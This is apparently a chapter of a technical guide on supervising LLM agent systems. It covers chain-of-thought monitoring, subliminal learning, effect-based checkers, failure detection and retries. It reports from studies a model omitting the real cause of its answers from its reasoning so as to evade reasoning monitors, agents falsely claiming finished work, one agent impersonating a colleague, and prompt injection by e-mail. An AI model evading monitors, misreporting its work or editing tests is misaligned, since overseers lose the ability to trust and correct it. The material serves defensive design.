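Many current models reason in writing before they answer or act. If this text, called a chain of thought, reflects how the model reached its decision, it could reveal a bad reason behind a harmless-looking message. For example, the code worker might write that removing the comma is a shortcut and that it hasn't checked for duplicate names.

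*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. It leaves open how much direct or indirect training pressure the reasoning can take before it becomes much less useful to a monitor. A few months later, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They used a model to score both, and several frontier models did well on difficult benchmarks.

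By September 2026, the evidence was less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. As in earlier research, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions, because an action often doesn't show whether a poor result was an honest mistake. But monitors that read only the reasoning got less information from Astra than from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes shorter chains of thought, sometimes almost empty, that often leave out the evidence a monitor needs.

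Most of the difference disappears when OpenAI compares longer chains of thought matched for length, but some remains. In one test with health questions, a change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. A checker could understand this reasoning and still miss the real cause of the shift, because the text leaves it out.

Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the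 correct answer, so its written reasoning did not show how it found the answer.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), models in Astra's class could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, though most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed Astra to do so. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard problem inside unrelated text. The chain of thought is therefore still most useful to a supervisor on tasks where the model needs written reasoning. But Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, and an act as simple as dropping a comma from a file name may leave no trace in the chain of thought.

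OpenAI gives its monitors the model's reasoning, while Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its judge, because the two companies are trying to answer different questions. OpenAI wants to know whether a bad result was intentional, which depends on why the model acted, and the reasoning may be the only evidence of that. Anthropic wants to know whether the user permitted an action. That depends on what the user said, and the agent's account of it can only mislead the judge. The support assistant's checker should therefore decide on a reply without reading the mail worker's reasoning, but the session log should keep that reasoning for anyone who investigates later.

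### Messages without readable meaning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a case in which even a careful reader of every message would find nothing. They called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

1. A model, the teacher, gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
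2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these answers without seeing the instruction.
4. The student answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often names the teacher's animal, although no training example mentions an animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a small open model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards.

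The effect is fragile. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the same student named wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. They trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized addition and disappeared when they trained the whole model. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Cloud and colleagues also saw it in GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through an OpenAI service whose method isn't public.

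The statistics of thousands of messages can carry the preference, even though each message on its own is just a list of numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher began with each number retained 40 to 92% of the effect in a small model. A checker could notice unusual statistics, but it couldn't infer from them that the numbers mean "wolf". A student can also pick up a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), so testing it only for the teacher's trait may miss the change. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a variant that doesn't need numbers, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions.

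The support assistant's workers don't train on each other's messages, so they can't pick up each other's faults that way during a repair. This could happen if the company later trained a new mail worker on the old one's replies. Reading those replies and removing the bad ones might not stop the new worker from learning the old one's faults.

Builders can also give up readable messages on purpose. A model represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Two models can exchange these vectors directly, which can save the time spent turning them into words and processing those words again. The receiver also gets details that the sender would lose by choosing one word at a time. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can carry up to 65,536 bits, enough for 256 of the signing keys that an attacker wanted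 from the repository.

A checker can see such a vector and confirm its length, but cannot look up what it means. It could ask the receiving model to put the vector into words, but would then have to trust that the description was honest and accurate. The support assistant should keep using text, since a customer waiting for an e-mail gains nothing from a slightly faster exchange.

Unreadable steps can also become more common inside a single model. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs internal vectors through the same layers several times before producing a word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning.

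### Checking consequences instead of words

If words are so hard to judge, a checker could look at what an action does instead. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper to do this. When an agent proposes a shell command, Caper saves the state of the container, runs the command there with the network off, and holds back the output. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, the container keeps the new state, so the command doesn't have to run again. Otherwise Caper restores the old state and tells the agent why.

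With Caper, 7.8% of the 102 tasks with a hidden danger ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for the six existing systems. Caper blocked only one of the 102 safe versions of these tasks. On SABER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for the other systems. Running the command is important, because when Wu, Chen and colleagues had the effects predicted instead of observed, harm fell but false blocking did not. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also replaces a model's prediction with a test run. In one example, the run reveals that a draft would publish private information, and the agent revises it.

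This is strong evidence that a checker of commands should observe effects where it can, although Caper's designers tested their own system and ran each task once. Observing effects also suits the bug report that the code worker might take as an instruction. The checker can let the worker act in the sandbox and judge the result, instead of predicting how the worker will read the text. It should keep that result rather than rerun the worker, because a model may behave differently the next time.

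Caper still needs a model to judge whether an effect is wanted, because deleting a folder is right in one task and wrong in another. That model has the weaknesses of any model judge. Caper can also only undo changes inside the container. It can't reverse a payment or a sent e-mail, so it keeps the network off and reports attempted connections.

The world may also change between the test and the real action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has read that a copy of some data is ready for use. If the copy then fails a check, using it is no longer safe. Adding a routine note to the copy's record also changes the version number but does no harm, so refusing to act after any change would block safe actions too. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes comparing the actual outcome with the approved one before any later work continues.

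Another limit is that observing consequences covers only the situations the builder tries, and customers will try others. A checker can run the line that removes the comma on a copy of the program and confirm that the export now works. It detects the overwritten file only if someone thinks to export "Sales 1,2" and "Sales 12" one after the other.

The reply about Halden contains nothing to run, and a test delivery would show only one e-mail going to the right address, with no private name in it and no file changed. The test would not show the consequence, which is what the competitor concludes from the reply. To stop the reply, an employee has to read the question together with the answer, know who is asking, and know that the discount is confidential.

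## Detecting that a model has failed

An employee can stop the reply about Halden only if something alerts him to it. In Erlang, a process that crashes sends an exit signal, which serves as the alert. But a model that makes a mistake usually keeps running, and the harness keeps acting on its output.

### Five kinds of failure

A worker built around a model can fail in five ways, and simple mechanisms detect four of them.

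| Failure | Example in the support assistant | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The code worker's harness runs out of memory and exits | An exit signal |
| Hang | The harness waits for a model service that never answers | A timeout |
| Runaway spending | The code worker runs the same failing test 400 times | A budget for steps, tokens or money |
| Malformed output | A bug report lacks a required field | A format check |
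| Silent failure | The code worker repairs the wrong function and returns "fixed" | None of these |

A crash should be the easiest failure to detect, but a harness can conceal it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents under an orchestrator. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter ended the run by rejecting a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A harness that can't continue should exit with the error so that the supervisor receives it.

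Timeouts miss some stalled runs. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. The agent renamed its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A timeout on each call would not have helped, because the model kept returning output. A limit on the number of turns would have ended the run sooner. Pathak recommends in *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models* that the orchestrator enforce such a limit.

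*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents of runaway spending in live systems, with causes such as endless loops and unlimited retries. A budget limits the damage, but exceeding it doesn't show whether the model is stuck in a loop or working on a difficult bug. The support assistant's builder could start with a budget of twice the cost of the most expensive successful repair so far.

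Malformed output can do little harm even when it is frequent, because the harness can reject it immediately. *MASLab* (2025) examines an extreme case, in which format errors caused 57% of the failures of a multi-agent system running a small model on a set of maths problems.

Silent failures are also frequent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs by models from eight families. In 36% of them, the agent falsely reported completing an action, such as issuing a refund. In 44%, it reported that it couldn't finish or passed the customer to a person, which a supervisor can detect much more easily. The rest were ambiguous.

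### How far an error travels

To find out where errors begin, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections. Most of the tasks were questions that required research, and some involved programming. A separate instance of Claude read all of each run and filled in a 38-field form. It identified the earliest error whose consequences led to the failure, then recorded each "hop", meaning each point where the run reused the wrong belief or state.

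The median distance between an error and its symptom was five hops. In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the error typically entered after 18% of the run, and the symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later. Of the 95 runs, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. A supervisor with timeouts and budgets might have detected the 23, but the other 72 would have looked like finished work.

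In 68 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, they had it in their input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

These figures do not measure how often agents overlook evidence in general. Every run in the sample failed, so it omits runs in which an agent noticed and repaired its error. Wang and colleagues also had no second, human annotation to compare with Claude's. The closest comparison was an existing human label for the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs, which was within one step of Claude's starting point in 52 runs. The study does show that the information needed to catch an error is often already in the session log.

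Cemri, Pan and co-authors (2025) sorted more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs into 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group, specification problems, includes disobeying the task and repeating steps. The second, misalignment between agents, includes not asking for clarification. The third, verification problems, includes stopping too early and checking the wrong thing. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, an analysis of more than 200 records put the groups' shares at about 42%, 37% and 21%.

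Repeated steps eventually exhaust a budget, but most of the other failure modes trigger none of the simple mechanisms. The name of a failure mode also does little to help a builder choose a check. Wang and colleagues found "incorrect verification" in 44 of their runs, with five kinds of origin. In 16 of those runs the verifier had accepted an invented fact, and in six it had checked a solution to the wrong task, so the same check would not have caught both.

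### Conditions that stop the worker

Armstrong expected programmers to turn errors into exceptions. A builder can do the same for a model by writing conditions that ordinary code checks at each step.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used simulated airline bookings to study failures that tools don't report. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, so a model can cancel a booking against the airline's policy without getting an error. With GPT-4o mini, an older small model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong although no tool had reported an error. Reddy and colleagues added four gates, short functions that read the proposed call and the current database, then allow or reject the call. One gate rejects cancellations that the fare rules don't allow. Another rejects changes to any record the model has not read in the current session.

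The gates raised the share of completed tasks from 29.6% to 42.0% in 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 runs gave nearly the same gain. Almost all of it came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 rejections were all correct. Only 5% of another gate's rejections were correct, so a builder has to test each condition separately. If a gate crashes, the harness lets the call through, because Reddy and colleagues wanted to avoid blocking legitimate calls. But a supervisor should treat a broken check as a failed one, for the same reason that a sandbox should fail closed.

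Conditions can also test what a tool returns. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that 11 of 15 public research services accept some plausible mistake in a request, such as a misnamed filter, and return a normal-looking wrong result. One condition that exposes this is that the matching and non-matching records must add up:

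N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a bug tracker has 40 open reports about exports, 12 of them from paying customers. The assistant queries the tracker for those 12 but misnames the filter, and the tracker ignores the filter and returns all 40. The harness then queries for the export reports that are not from paying customers and gets 40 again. The two counts should add up to 40 but add up to 80, so at least one of them is wrong.

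Dip and colleagues' system, SilentGuard, checks the result once more and, if the condition still fails, withholds the number from the model. In tests of seven open models with deliberately faulty tools, this cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy when the tools worked. Withholding the number was more reliable than only warning the model. With warnings alone, 70.1% of the answers were still wrong, because the models usually reported the suspect number anyway. The frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with the warning, with 11.3% of its answers wrong, but two other GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in more than half of their runs.

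With SilentGuard, the share of correct answers under these faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the system mostly answered that it could not determine the count. This is still an improvement for a supervisor, which can pass an unanswered question to a person.

For the export bug, a suitable condition is that exporting reports with different titles creates as many files as there are reports. A program can generate the titles, each with and without punctuation, so nobody has to think of "Sales 1,2" and "Sales 12". The line that removes commas fails this condition, so the checker rejects the change, the code worker's harness exits with the reason "fewer files than reports", and the supervisor receives an ordinary exit signal.

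### Tests and records outside the model's control

A code worker that can edit the tests can pass them without repairing anything. In the support assistant, the checker can run the tests from the main branch in a fresh sandbox, applying only the worker's changes to the program. If the repair comes with a new test for the reported bug, that test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. Ordinary code can confirm this, although a badly written test may fail on the old code for an unrelated reason.

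Protected tests still cover only what their writers thought of. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks and confirms 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its unit tests but broke a security requirement.

The same protection should apply to any file that controls the system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents the failures of one personal assistant over eight weeks. In one failure, the model saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which the surrounding program treated as a control file. For the next 13 hours, the model answered every message with a short acknowledgment that the program deleted before delivery, so the user received nothing even though every component was working as designed.

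The checker needs to compare any claim that work is finished with a record that the model does not write. For example, before a reply from the mail worker promising that "the next release will contain the fix" leaves the company, the checker can check with the repository gateway whether a programmer has accepted the change, and block the reply if not. Advani's results are weak evidence that independent checks help. False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Only the telecom tasks had such a check, so the difference could have another cause.

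Isolation can also interfere with such comparisons. The longest failure in Wu's record lasted 60 days because macOS was blocking a backup job. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic programs, which returned empty results that the diagnosis recorded as normal. A supervisor that inspects a sandbox has to distinguish an empty folder from one it has no permission to read.

### Where no condition can be written

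Reddy and colleagues' gates work only for rules that code can decide from the proposed action and the current data. They can enforce a rule against changing the number of passengers, but not a rule that allows exceptions for customers with a good reason, because someone has to judge the reason.

Even for simple data requests, an exact condition is not always available. Dip and colleagues examined 84 operations in 13 public services and found an exact condition for 61. For tools without one, SilentGuard learns patterns from correct responses and only warns when a result breaks a pattern.

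Some faults also satisfy every condition. If the bug tracker treats "export" and "exporter" as the same word in all its queries, the totals are wrong but still add up. When Dip and colleagues tested the finished system on six new types of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Conditions on the tracker's answers also can't reveal that the model sent the wrong query. If the assistant leaves out "from paying customers", the tracker returns 40, which is the correct answer to the query it received.

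The trajectory study supports the same conclusion. Claude judged that tests would have detected the error in only 20 of the 95 runs, while comparing the agents' beliefs with their environment would have detected it in 41. Nobody reran the tasks to confirm this.

Deciding whether the support assistant's reply answers the customer's question also takes judgment, so someone has to read some of the replies. Wu's assistant had 4,286 unit tests, but a person found about 70% of its 22 silent failures by reading what it sent. In one case, an error message got into the material for a digest, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI platform Hugging Face. Wu counted only failures that the automatic checks had missed, so the count doesn't show how useful the tests were, but it does show that regular reading can catch failures they miss.

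An employee could read 20 random replies a week. If 5% of all replies are wrong, each sample has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one wrong reply. The employee still has to recognise the error, but a fault that affects many replies is unlikely to go unnoticed for months.

### Why half the alarms can be false

When no exact condition defines failure, the detector can be a trained classifier or a model judge. Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than real ones.

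Suppose the support assistant completes 1,000 repairs and gets 5% of them wrong. A detector catches 90% of the wrong repairs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct ones.

- Of the 50 wrong repairs, it catches 45 and misses 5.
- Of the 950 correct repairs, it flags 47.5 on average, or about 48.

About half of the detector's 93 alarms are false. It is still useful, because an employee can review 93 repairs instead of 1,000 and find 45 of the 50 wrong ones. Only about 0.6% of the repairs without an alarm are wrong.

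In general, if *p* is the share of wrong runs, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate on correct runs, the share of alarms that are false is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a better model gets only 1% of repairs wrong, the same detector raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. With about 85% of the alarms false, the employee may stop taking them seriously.

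Real detectors can be worse than this example. In Dip and colleagues' tests, a model judge that received the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without. If 5% of 1,000 runs had a fault, it would raise about 41 correct alarms and 132 false ones. A detector that costs more to run isn't always better. Advani found that a simple classifier trained on the wording of earlier runs separated false claims of success from true ones better than any of the model judges. Confident closing messages tended to mislead the judges. Such a classifier has to learn from the builder's own cases.

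Checking every step makes a false alarm more likely. If a repair has 20 steps and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of correct repairs will trigger at least one. The supervisor should therefore stop a worker immediately when an exact condition fails, but after a less certain alarm it should let the worker finish and hold the result for an employee to review.

### Breaking the system on purpose

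A supervisor that has never raised an alarm may be watching a healthy system, or it may be broken. Builders can find out by causing failures deliberately, which is called fault injection. In Wu's system, 67 checks reported success for months without running any code, because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field. Wu found the problem after deliberately breaking something that a new check should have caught and seeing the check still pass.

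To test the support assistant, the builder can replace the code worker's model with a short program, as in the boundary tests, and make it fail in each of the five ways:

1. It exits in the middle of a repair.
2. It accepts a request and never answers.
3. It asks for the same file again and again.
4. It returns a result that is not on the list.
5. It removes the commas from file names and returns "fixed".

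Testing also needs to include faulty tools. Dip and colleagues' test server returns the same wrong number on every call, with a normal success code, so repeating the call doesn't expose the fault. The support assistant's repository search could likewise leave out the one file that contains the bug.

For each fault, the builder records whether the supervisor reacted, how long it took, what reason it logged, and whether a message left the company first. The test should also include runs without a fault, to measure the false-alarm rate for the calculation above. It should run on a copy of the system that is not connected to real customers.

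The alarm also needs testing. Wu describes a nine-hour outage of the assistant's message gateway in which three safeguards failed. A rule for quiet hours suppressed the alarms, another program only wrote a warning to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. If the support assistant notifies employees through its own mail gateway, a crash of that gateway also blocks the alarm. The builder can stop the gateway and check whether anyone gets a message by another route.

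Fault injection covers only failures someone has thought of. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them in advance. The checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked a repeat of 13. Someone who did not write the support assistant's checks should therefore choose some of the faults, and the builder should add a fault for every real failure an employee discovers.

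## Whether running a failed step again helps

When a supervisor detects that a worker has failed, its simplest option is to restart the worker and repeat the step. This often works with ordinary software, but with a model it depends on why the step failed and whether anything differs on the second attempt.

### Which part of an Erlang system is predictable

Ordinary software is not always deterministic, despite its reputation. An Erlang system as a whole can produce different outputs from the same input, because messages from different senders can arrive in any order. Suppose a process holding the number 3 receives "add 1" from one sender and "double" from another. The result is 8 if the addition arrives first and 7 if the doubling does. Five messages from five senders can arrive in 120 different orders, and a test may never produce the one that causes a problem.

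What an engineer can predict is a single handler, the code with which a process responds to one message. If *s* is the state of the process and *m* is the message, then

(*s*′, replies) = *f*(*s*, *m*)

where *s*′ is the new state. The function *f* gives the same result every time, as long as the handler doesn't use the clock, a random number or other outside data. Anyone who has the starting state and the messages in their order of arrival can therefore work out exactly what the process did.

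### Why restarts work

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, examined failures of the fault-tolerant computers sold by his employer, Tandem. After he excluded problems such as recurring faults in new products, software accounted for about a quarter of the outages. He considered this share low because he estimated that each system contained several thousand bugs. Tandem supplied about four million lines of code, and he guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived testing.

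Gray's explanation was that most of the remaining bugs were transient. If a program resets its state and retries the failed operation, the operation usually succeeds. He called such faults Heisenbugs, because they tend to disappear when a programmer looks for them, and called the persistent ones Bohrbugs. A Bohrbug fails the same way every time, so testers find it and programmers remove it. The bugs that survive need rare circumstances, such as a full disk, a brief device fault or two messages arriving in an unlucky order. Those circumstances have usually changed by the second attempt.

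Gray tested retrying on the spooler, the program that queues print jobs. When one of its processes detected a fault, it stopped and a second process retried the operation. In the logs of several dozen systems, only 1 of 132 software faults recurred on the retry. He also cites a study of a mainframe operating system, MVS/XA, whose recovery routines succeeded in keeping the system running 76% of the time.

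The spooler figure is impressive, but it comes from one well-tested program whose processes checked their own data. If a process printed the wrong page without detecting the error, the log would not record the failure.

Retrying can help much less with less mature software. Users of the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database reported 139 distinct serious bugs in the late 1990s. Of these, 113 did not depend on outside circumstances, so a retry would hit them again. One release of Apache, for example, crashed whenever a browser sent it a very long address. Another 14 bugs depended on circumstances that were likely to persist, such as a full disk, and only 12 on passing ones. These are counts of bugs, while Gray counted failures, and people may not bother to report a crash they can't reproduce. Still, the counts suggest that restarting works best after developers have removed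 most of the persistent faults.

Retrying a failed step helps only if something around the program has changed. Running more copies of the program doesn't remove its bugs. Armstrong wrote on an Erlang mailing list in 2003 that replicating faulty software only makes matters worse, because two programs then fail for the same reason. Gray makes the same point about two processors that execute the same instructions in lockstep. This arrangement survives a broken processor, but a programming bug stops both copies at once.

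### Sampling

In a model, the handler itself can vary. It produces text one token at a time, and for each position it calculates a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

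The random draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. In practice, the output often varies between runs even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, though either setting should make it repeatable.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Computers store most fractional numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme example:

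(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a huge number. The sums inside a model rarely go this badly wrong, but a model computes a great many of them.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the calculations that produce a model's output normally don't depend on the order in which the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish, so that order doesn't explain why outputs differ between runs, although people often blame it. If the server processes exactly the same set of requests again, it gets exactly the same results.

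A customer can't arrange that, because a server handles requests from many users together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and affects how the software divides each sum among the processor's cores. On a quiet server, two cores might calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* separately and then add the results. On a busy one, a single core might add all four numbers in turn. The rounding differs slightly, and if two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can decide which one scores higher, which changes the text that every later token is based on.

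Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

They then replaced the relevant calculations with batch-invariant versions, which add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. The fix slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

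The dependence on batch size also matters for isolation. The contents of one customer's request do not enter another's calculation. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that requests in the same batch affect each other only through how the software groups its sums. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker could use the resulting variation in outputs to infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load. This resembles Lampson's program that reads data from slowdowns, though it would be a poor way to steal a password.

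### Reproducible inference in 2026

A builder who runs an open model can now turn on reproducible output in vLLM or SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's mode builds on the work at Thinking Machines Lab.

Batch-invariant calculations can still reduce the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured in *CoRun*. Their alternative keeps the standard calculations but fixes the batch size. The server processes each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of exactly 256 places, filling empty places with dummy requests. This produced 15 to 324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant mode.

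Zhao and colleagues tested whether outputs were repeatable by running 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch, with at most 8 tokens per answer. Answers this short would not have revealed the different birthplaces in the Feynman test, but the team also checked whether the probability of each chosen token matched exactly. This is a stricter test because it detects a numerical difference before it changes a word.

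The dummy requests waste a lot of work when the server is quiet, so CoRun suits large evaluations better than an assistant that answers one customer at a time. It also doesn't guarantee the same output on different hardware or after a software update. *LLM-42* makes only selected requests reproducible. The server generates their text in the usual fast way, checks it against a slower reproducible calculation, and rolls back if the two differ. The support assistant's builder would have to select the code worker's requests in advance, because reproducible mode can't recover an answer that the server produced without it.

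Customers of hosted models have less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that changes when the company makes system changes that may affect outputs. Microsoft, which offers a similar setting, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that the setting is marked as deprecated in the older of two interfaces and missing from the newer one.

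Some models no longer accept a temperature setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 is one of them, and OpenRouter silently ignores the setting if a program sends it. OpenRouter also describes the removal of sampling settings for Claude Opus 4.7. A harness written for an older model may therefore still request temperature zero and get no error, even though the setting has no effect on the output.

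Many builders don't need identical text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, distinguishes bitwise, distributional and semantic stability. Two replies to the customer with the broken export button can make the same promise in different words, so they have semantic but not bitwise stability. A supervisor mostly needs the code worker to get the repair right about as often next week as it does today, which is closer to distributional stability.

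### When a second attempt can succeed

Retries are useful when a model's output varies between runs. Suppose the code worker finds two functions that could contain the export bug and starts with the wrong one in three runs out of ten. A new run will probably start with the right one. If the server were fully reproducible and the harness sent the same context with the same seed, the worker would repeat its mistake exactly, and a transient fault would become a persistent one.

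With an open model, the builder can choose a new seed for each attempt and write it to the session log. Each attempt is then different, but an engineer can repeat any of them later, as long as the hardware and software stay the same.

Other failures recur whatever random seed the model uses. If the mail worker left the comma out of its bug report, the code worker won't find out, however many times it runs, that the export fails only for names with a comma. Retrying also won't help if the model misunderstands a programming library because of something in its training data. Starting five code workers on the same model doesn't help either, because all five share that training. In these cases the supervisor has to change something that contributes to the failure, for example by getting the customer's original wording, using another model or asking an employee.

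Tool failures need the same distinction. Pathak recommends that the code around each tool, rather than the model's instructions, sort errors into those worth retrying, those not worth retrying and those that need a person. A call rejected with "too many requests" will probably succeed in a minute, but retrying one rejected with "not permitted" only uses up the worker's budget.

### How much three attempts help

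Suppose the code worker fails on 20% of its attempts, and the checker recognises every failure. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that three in a row all fail is

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose the overall failure rate is the same, but 5% of the bug reports are impossible for this model and it fails on them every time. The other 95% must then account for the remaining 15 percentage points, so the failure rate on each of those is 0.15/0.95, or about 15.8%. The chance that three attempts all fail becomes

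0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%

This is almost seven times as high, although a test with one attempt per report would give 20% in both cases.

| Attempts so far, all failed | Chance of this, independent failures | Chance of this, 5% impossible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds, 5% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 63% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 6% |

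If failures were independent, the next attempt would always have an 80% chance of success. In the mixed case, each failure raises the chance that the report is one of the impossible ones, to 25% after one failure and 93% after three. A second attempt is therefore clearly worth making, but a fourth would mostly waste money.

Real bug reports vary in difficulty, rather than being either possible or impossible to fix. If *q* is the failure rate on a particular report, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is the average of *q*ᵏ over all reports. This is never lower than the average failure rate raised to the power *k*, and the two are equal only if every report is equally hard or *k* is 1. The simple calculation of 0.2³ therefore gives the lowest possible chance that three attempts all fail, for any mixture of reports with an average failure rate of 0.2.

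To find out which case applies, the builder can take 50 old bug reports with known repairs and run the code worker ten times on each. If each run had an independent 20% chance of failing, all ten runs on a given report would fail about one time in ten million. Even one report on which all ten runs fail is therefore good evidence of a persistent problem, and an engineer should read that report to find the cause.

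Results on the same task can vary a lot between runs, even when a model's settings should make it deterministic. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Atıl and others on hosted models with such settings, which found a gap of up to 70% in task scores between the best and worst outcomes available across repeated runs. To produce a gap that large, the model must have got many questions right in one run and wrong in another, so a retry had a real chance of helping. However, this was the extreme case, and the figure doesn't show how many questions the model got wrong every time.

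### Retries that make things worse

These calculations assume that the checker catches every failure. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong repairs, and the supervisor repeats the step until a repair passes. On a report that the model can't solve, a single attempt has a 10% chance of getting a wrong repair past the checker. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 27% over three attempts and 65% over ten.

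Retries need a limit, and the checker should treat a success on the fifth attempt with more suspicion than one on the first. The session log must also keep the failed attempts, because an employee who sees only the final "fixed" can't know that four earlier repairs failed.

Retries also help an attacker. If a hostile e-mail has a 5% chance of taking over the mail worker on each run, it has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs. When the checker stops a reply to the wrong address, the supervisor should hold the e-mail for an employee instead of running the step again. The attacker can still resend the e-mail, which is another reason for the mail gateway to limit how many messages it accepts from each sender.

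Running a failed step again can repeat its effects, such as sending the customer a second reply, so the supervisor must determine what the first attempt did before it starts another.

### Asking a different model

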